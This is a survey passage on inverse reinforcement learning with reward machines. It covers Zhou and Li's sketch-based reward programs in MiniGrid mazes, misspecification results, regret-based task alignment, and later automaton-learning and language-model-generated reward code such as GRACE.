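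The completed machines also sped up the training of new agents in the same larger mazes as the AAAI experiments. In KeyCorridor, the larger mazes have bigger rooms but the same number of rows. The number of rows matters because the hole values fix how many openings the budget covers. Zhou and Li had said that the similar limit in their AAAI program should generalize as long as the number of doors does not change too much.

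A single demonstration was enough to reach an average return of 0.8 in DoorKey and KeyCorridor and 0.7 in ObstructedMaze. The ObstructedMaze result looks like an improvement on the AAAI algorithm, whose performance there dropped sharply with fewer than six demonstrations. However, the ICML paper does not include the AAAI algorithm among its baselines, so there is no controlled comparison of the two.

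Zhou and Li again tested how much the constraint and the inferred numbers contribute:

| Test | DoorKey | KeyCorridor | ObstructedMaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference without a constraint | High return, but after more frames | No high return | No high return |
| Inference with constraints on signs only | Not reported | Similar return, in fewer frames | Similar return |
| Random values that satisfy the full constraint, larger maze | Some progress, far below the inferred values | No progress | Not reported |

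In the two harder tasks, the algorithm needed more than the demonstrations, but specifying which events to reward and which to penalize provided nearly all the extra help it needed. Zhou and Li suggest that the full constraint for KeyCorridor excludes some good values. Weakening the constraint in the same way had made training less stable with the AAAI algorithm.

The sign constraints do not rule out the pick-up-and-drop loophole. The agents evidently did not get stuck on it, but a designer who wants to rule it out for every future agent still needs the inequality between the two holes.

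In the KeyCorridor test with random values, agents trained with the inferred values did well, but they needed about as many frames as agents with the default reward, whereas in the main experiments they needed far fewer.

### Three machines for ObstructedMaze

The algorithm depends on the structure it receives, and Zhou and Li tested three structures for ObstructedMaze. Each has only three states: the start, a state for after the agent has seen the target ball, and the end. Until the agent sees the ball, unlocking a door is the main milestone. Opening boxes and picking up or dropping balls and keys earn advances from a budget, which starts afresh after each unlocking. The machines differ in what they add to this scheme:

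- **SRM1** rewrites past rewards. When the agent unlocks a door, the machine cancels the advances since the previous unlocking. It then rewards four earlier actions that made the unlocking possible: opening the box with the right key, picking up that key, picking up the ball that blocked the door, and putting a ball down.
- **SRM2** does no rewriting but has an overall cap. Once the rewards for opening and unlocking doors have used up an amount equal to the reward for finding the target, the agent earns nothing more for exploring.
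- **SRM3** has neither the rewriting nor the cap.

The rewriting goes beyond the formal definition of an SRM, which assigns a reward only to the latest step. SRM1 needs access to the stored experience from which the policy learns. It is appealing because the engineer does not have to decide in advance whether picking up a certain ball is useful; the machine can determine this once a door is open.

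SRM1 performed best of the three machines in the two-room maze but transferred worst to the nine-room maze, so an engineer who tested them only in the small maze would have chosen the wrong one for the larger maze. Zhou and Li used SRM2 for their main transfer result.

Zhou and Li suggest that rewriting leaves too few rewards in a large maze for the agent to learn from. This is plausible, since an agent that rarely unlocks a door seldom triggers the selective rewards. But the main ObstructedMaze program in their AAAI paper also canceled and reassigned past rewards, and they reported that it transferred to nine rooms and trained agents faster than the default reward, so rewriting does not prevent transfer by itself. The two papers used different inference algorithms, which could have produced different hole values, and neither paper includes a test of the rewriting step with all the numbers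 held fixed.

The engineer still had to choose the structure, and Krug and Neider criticize the method for requiring this input for every new task. Their own algorithm builds the automaton. It starts with a single-state machine and compares the machine's rewards with those from the environment. Whenever the two differ, it adds the trajectory to a list of counterexamples and uses a constraint solver to find a machine with as few states as possible that agrees with the whole list. This removes the engineer's work only where the environment already gives the relevant rewards. In KeyCorridor, the default reward comes only when the agent gets the ball, so the algorithm would have no rewards for keys or doors to learn from.

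## Distrust of the single learned reward, and reward code written by language models, 2023 to 2026

One weakness of the 2022 methods was that an engineer had to write the structure by hand. Another was that both methods infer a single set of reward values and train every later agent on it, so an error in those values affects all of those agents. Zhou and Li turned to the second problem in 2023, while other researchers looked for ways to have a computer write the structure.

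### When the model of the expert is wrong

Every IRL algorithm assumes something about how an expert's rewards lead to the expert's behavior. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examined what happens when the assumption is false. They studied the three most common assumptions:

- Optimality: the expert always takes a best action.
- Boltzmann rationality: the expert takes an action with probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)). Q* is the highest total reward still obtainable after the action, and β controls how strongly the expert favors better actions.
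- Maximal causal entropy: the expert maximizes total reward plus a bonus for randomness, weighted by a number α. The discriminator formula that Zhou and Li took from Fu and colleagues rests on this assumption.

Let R* be the expert's true reward, g the rule the expert actually uses to turn rewards into a policy, and f the rule the algorithm assumes. With unlimited data, the algorithm arrives at a reward R_H for which f(R_H) = g(R*), so R_H would explain the expert's behavior if the expert followed f. Skalse and Abate count the result as a success if R_H has the same optimal policies as R* or, by a stricter standard, if it ranks all policies in the same order.

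The optimality assumption is not robust to any error. Boltzmann rationality is the most robust, and still leads to the right optimal policies if the expert takes every action occasionally and the best actions most often. However, it preserves the full ranking only if the sole mistake is the value of β, and maximal causal entropy does so only if the sole mistake is the value of α.

None of the three is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong model of the environment. Suppose an expert with a discount factor of 0.5 takes 1 point now over 3 points two steps later, because the later points are worth 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 after discounting. An algorithm that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will conclude that the later reward is worth less than 1/0.81 ≈ 1.23 points, under half its true value. Skalse and Abate found this sensitivity surprising, since researchers usually choose the discount factor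 somewhat arbitrarily.

These theorems require an exact match, so they don't show whether a small mistake causes only a small error in the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) studied this question in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* by measuring the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies the same way. They concluded that very mild errors in the assumption can produce very large errors in the reward.

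Skalse and Abate are mainly concerned with learning what people really want. Someone who only wants to imitate an expert can accept a wrong reward if it produces the right behavior. The 2022 methods fall between these two aims, because Zhou and Li reused the inferred rewards in larger mazes. Skalse and Abate prove that no standard assumption, even a correct one, can guarantee the right optimal policies once the environment's dynamics change. They also note that their negative results can fail when the reward must come from a restricted set. A sketch with five holes restricts the reward severely, so it may offer some protection. But their theorems cover rewards for single steps, not rewards that depend on history.

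### Rewards that align with a task

In *PAGAR*, Zhou and Li (2023) cited false assumptions about the expert and ambiguity as reasons why IRL can fail at the intended task. They presented a revised version at NeurIPS in 2024.

In the revised version, Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stop looking for the one reward that the expert was maximizing. They define a task by a set of acceptable policies and a partial ranking that puts every acceptable policy at least as high as every unacceptable one. Let U_r(π) be the average total reward of policy π under the reward function r. Then r is task-aligned if

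U_r(π) < U_r(π′) for every unacceptable policy π and every acceptable policy π′.

Suppose a policy is acceptable if it reaches the goal in at least 90% of attempts. A reward of 1 for reaching the goal is then task-aligned, because the average reward equals the success rate. A reward function that also rewards every pick-up of the key is not, because a policy can raise its score by repeatedly picking up and dropping the key. The looser 2023 definition required only that the highest scores guarantee success and the lowest guarantee failure, and allowed either outcome for scores in between.

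The expert's own reward may fail the stricter test even if the expert does the task well. Zhou and Li therefore treat demonstrations as weak evidence and keep every reward under which the expert does well enough:

R_δ = { r : U_r(E) − max_π U_r(π) ≥ δ }.

U_r(E) is the average total reward of the demonstrations. With δ = −2, for example, the set contains every reward under which the best policy beats the expert by at most 2 points. With δ at its maximum, the set contains only the solutions of ordinary IRL.

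The agent then has to do reasonably well under all of these rewards. Its regret under a reward is the gap between the best possible score and its own:

Regret(π, r) = max_π′ U_r(π′) − U_r(π).

The method looks for the policy whose largest regret over the set R_δ is as small as possible. Suppose there are two candidate rewards and the best possible score under each is 10. Policy A scores 10 and 2, so its regrets are 0 and 8. Policy B scores 8 and 8, so its regrets are 2 and 2. The method chooses B because its largest regret is 2, while A's is 8. Ordinary IRL would choose A if it learned the first reward, and A would then do badly if the second reward was the one aligned with the task.

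This approach also makes the all-zero reward harmless. That reward is always in the set, since no policy can beat the expert under it. But every policy has zero regret under it, so it never determines the worst case.

In a small example in the 2023 version, a policy must visit each of two states with probability at least 0.5 within five steps, and only the action at the start matters. To succeed, the policy must choose one of the two actions with a probability between 0.5 and about 0.70. Ordinary IRL infers a reward for visiting only one of the states, and the optimal policy under that reward fails because it always chooses the same action. Minimizing the worst regret over a large enough set of rewards gives a policy that succeeds. The example suits the method because only a randomized policy can succeed, and a single reward always has an optimal policy that does not randomize.

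Zhou and Li prove that their method finds an acceptable policy under certain conditions. Roughly, the set of rewards must include task-aligned rewards that separate good policies from bad by a wide margin, and some policy close to the expert must have low regret under every reward in the set. Checking these conditions requires knowing which policies are acceptable. Zhou and Li suggest starting with a narrow set and adjusting it according to the results, but judging the results takes some knowledge of the task beyond the demonstrations.

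### Training against the worst case

The algorithm approximates the search for the worst regret with three neural networks: a reward, a policy called the protagonist, and a rival policy called the antagonist. It repeats four steps:

1. Both policies act in the environment.
2. The antagonist learns to maximize the current reward, and its score stands in for the best possible one.
3. The protagonist learns to maximize the same reward, using the antagonist's trajectories as well as its own.
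4. The reward network changes to widen the antagonist's lead over the protagonist. A penalty keeps it close to the set of rewards under which the expert does well enough.

Zhou and Li tested this on two MiniGrid tasks, a 6×6 version of DoorKey and SimpleCrossing, in which the agent must go through a gap in a wall. With 10 demonstrations, the method reached high returns in fewer steps than GAIL and VAIL, a variant of GAIL with a restricted discriminator. It also learned faster than VAIL from a single demonstration. It again beat the baselines in a harder test, where the demonstrations came from SimpleCrossing with one wall but the agents had to learn in mazes with two or three walls or with four rooms.

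On simulated robots, the method matched the IRL algorithm f-IRL in fewer iterations. Zhou and Li also combined the method with RECOIL, which learns from recorded data without acting in the environment. The average score over four runs rose from 80.8 to 92.9 on HalfCheetah, from 113.3 to 121 on Ant and from 106.9 to 111.2 on Hopper, and stayed at 108.4 on Walker2d.

In the 2022 comparisons, GAIL stayed near zero in the 8×8 DoorKey maze, while the reward program succeeded. In the later 6×6 experiment, an agent trained with a neural reward learned the task from 10 demonstrations, with no sketch or event detector. The smaller maze is easier, but the result suggests that GAIL's earlier failure was partly due to its training method and not only to its lack of knowledge about keys and doors.

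Zhou and Li describe their 2018 and 2022 methods as relying on "external information other than expert demonstrations". The new algorithm does not need that information, but its reward is no longer readable and is again a neural network. The algorithm returns only a policy.

### The CAREER project

The National Science Foundation grant that supported the 2024 paper has the opposite emphasis. Boston University (2024) announced on February 21 that Li had won the grant, a CAREER award for researchers early in their careers, for work on "specification-guided imitation learning". The central idea, according to the project summary in Boston University's *CAREER*, is that experts can supply more than demonstrations. Also according to the summary, rewards based on automata suit tasks with several stages much better than Markov rewards do, which was the premise of the SRM paper.

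Li explained to Stanton, in *BU ENG Researcher Wenchao Li Receives Prestigious NSF CAREER Award*, that a specification describes the task, while a demonstration shows how to do it. Writing down a safety rule is cheaper than crashing an expensive vehicle hundreds of times to produce examples of failure. In *Professor Wenchao Li Earns NSF CAREER Award*, Kleber reports that Li expects the five-year project to lead to "AI systems that are better aligned with users' intents".

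In his group's later work, the specification can replace the demonstrations entirely. In *One Subgoal at a Time*, Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) start with a task written in linear temporal logic, a language for requirements such as "avoid a until you reach b". They use an automaton to split the task into subgoals, each defined by what to reach and what to avoid. Their agent trains on single subgoals, with the things to avoid as hard constraints. On the four hardest navigation tasks, it satisfied formulas it had not seen before in 98% of attempts, compared with 87% for the best earlier method.

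### Reward code from a language model

Boston University's *Publications* page, which runs to 2026, lists no further paper by Li's group on reward programs or SRMs. Writing the structure still took effort, and by then language models could write code. Some early systems that used language models to write reward code needed a description of the task. Eureka, from 2023, needed the true reward to evaluate its candidate reward functions.

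Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, use only demonstrations. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model reads some of the expert's trajectories and writes a set of reward functions in Python.
2. The algorithm scores each function by how well it separates the expert's states from those of an agent acting at random, using the discriminator formula of Fu and colleagues.
3. The algorithm sends high-scoring functions back to the language model, along with states they misjudged and the rewards they gave. The language model rewrites the code, and only the best functions survive. This step repeats for up to 100 generations.
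4. An agent trains with the best function. Its trajectories join the examples of non-expert behavior, and the search resumes.

The last step can expose loopholes, because it counts against the reward function if behavior collects reward without resembling the expert's behavior. Sapora and colleagues used this feedback only on the simulated robots and judged it unnecessary elsewhere.

They tested GRACE on 20 tasks from BabyAI, a collection of gridworld tasks with written instructions. GRACE had 8 demonstrations per task and GAIL had 2,000, but GRACE had the higher success rate on 16 tasks and tied on the other four. Some of the results, next to those of an agent trained on the true reward:

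| Task | True reward | GAIL | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Open two doors in order | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Open a door in a given location | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Open the door that matches the key (new) | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Place an object between two others (new) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Sort balls into rooms by color (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

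The comparison with GAIL is uneven. GRACE's code reads each object's type and color as numbers, while GAIL's reward model had to recognize them in images. The language model also already has knowledge of keys and doors, which the engineer supplied in Zhou and Li's methods. Sapora and colleagues designed the three new tasks so that they could not have been in the language model's training data. Two were too hard even with the true reward, and on the third, GRACE's reward led to less than half the success rate achieved with the true reward.

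That third task also shows that a reward function can fit the data without fitting the task. Sapora and colleagues report that the search found a function that perfectly separated expert states from the others on every BabyAI task, yet the agent trained on the matching-door function usually failed. Other faults were visible in the code. In the two-door task, GRACE often proposed a reward that ignored the order of the doors, and in the sorting task it sometimes rewarded picking up both balls and dropping them anywhere. Only the final state of each demonstration counted as a positive example, which gives little information about the order of earlier events, whereas Zhou and Li's programs take the whole trajectory as input.

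GRACE's BabyAI scores are not comparable with the 2022 scores, because GRACE's states show the entire grid, whereas Zhou and Li's agents saw only part of it.

GRACE had less of an advantage on robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, its average returns were slightly higher than GAIL's on three robots, by margins smaller than the variation between runs. On Humanoid, the most complex of the four, GAIL's average return was higher, at 6,521 to GRACE's 5,809. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model struggled with the long lists of numbers describing the robot's state. Finding a reward took about 2,000 calls to the language model per task.

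The finished rewards are easy to inspect. The one for setting a timer on an Android phone gives full reward once the right digits are on the screen. According to a comment in the code, this counts as success even if the timer has not started. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the user wants, but the user can find it by reading the code.

Sapora and colleagues say that earlier work had not tried to recover a reward program from demonstrations "without utilizing any explicit task description or domain-specific design assumptions". Given Zhou and Li's 2022 papers, the claim is true only because it includes the phrase "or domain-specific design assumptions". Zhou and Li had already inferred reward programs from demonstrations and scored candidates with a discriminator of the same family, but an engineer wrote the structure of each program. The GRACE paper cites neither of the 2022 papers.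 GRACE also has no counterpart to Zhou and Li's symbolic constraint. A designer using GRACE can reject finished code that rewards picking up and dropping a key, but cannot impose the inequality that rules it out in advance.

### Recovering the automaton itself

A reward machine can also be learned from an expert's behavior, without a language model. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) starts from the observation that if an expert in the same place acts differently after two histories of events, those histories must have led to different states of the reward machine.

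Their algorithm collects all such pairs of histories and passes them to a SAT solver, a program that finds true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. The algorithm tries automata with one state, then two, and so on, until one fits. An IRL method then infers the rewards. Unlike Krug and Neider's algorithm, this one never observes a reward.

Shehab and colleagues prove that the result explains the expert's behavior after histories of any length if the algorithm is given the expert's behavior after histories of up to |S| × u² events, where |S| is the number of environment states and u is the largest number of machine states allowed. For a robot patrolling four rooms on a 16-cell grid, with a four-state machine, the bound is 256 events. In practice, histories of up to six events were enough to recover the machine exactly.

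The method needs the expert's exact action probabilities, which a handful of demonstrations cannot provide. Shehab and colleagues leave learning from a finite set of demonstrations to future work. A designer must still define the events, and the largest example has 60 environment states.

Some differences in reward do not affect behavior. In one example, a robot earns 1 point per step forever once it stacks blocks in the right order, but earns nothing more if it first passes through a forbidden arrangement. After either event, its actions no longer affect the reward, so it acts at random in both cases. More than 1,000 four-state automata fit this behavior, and so does one with three states.
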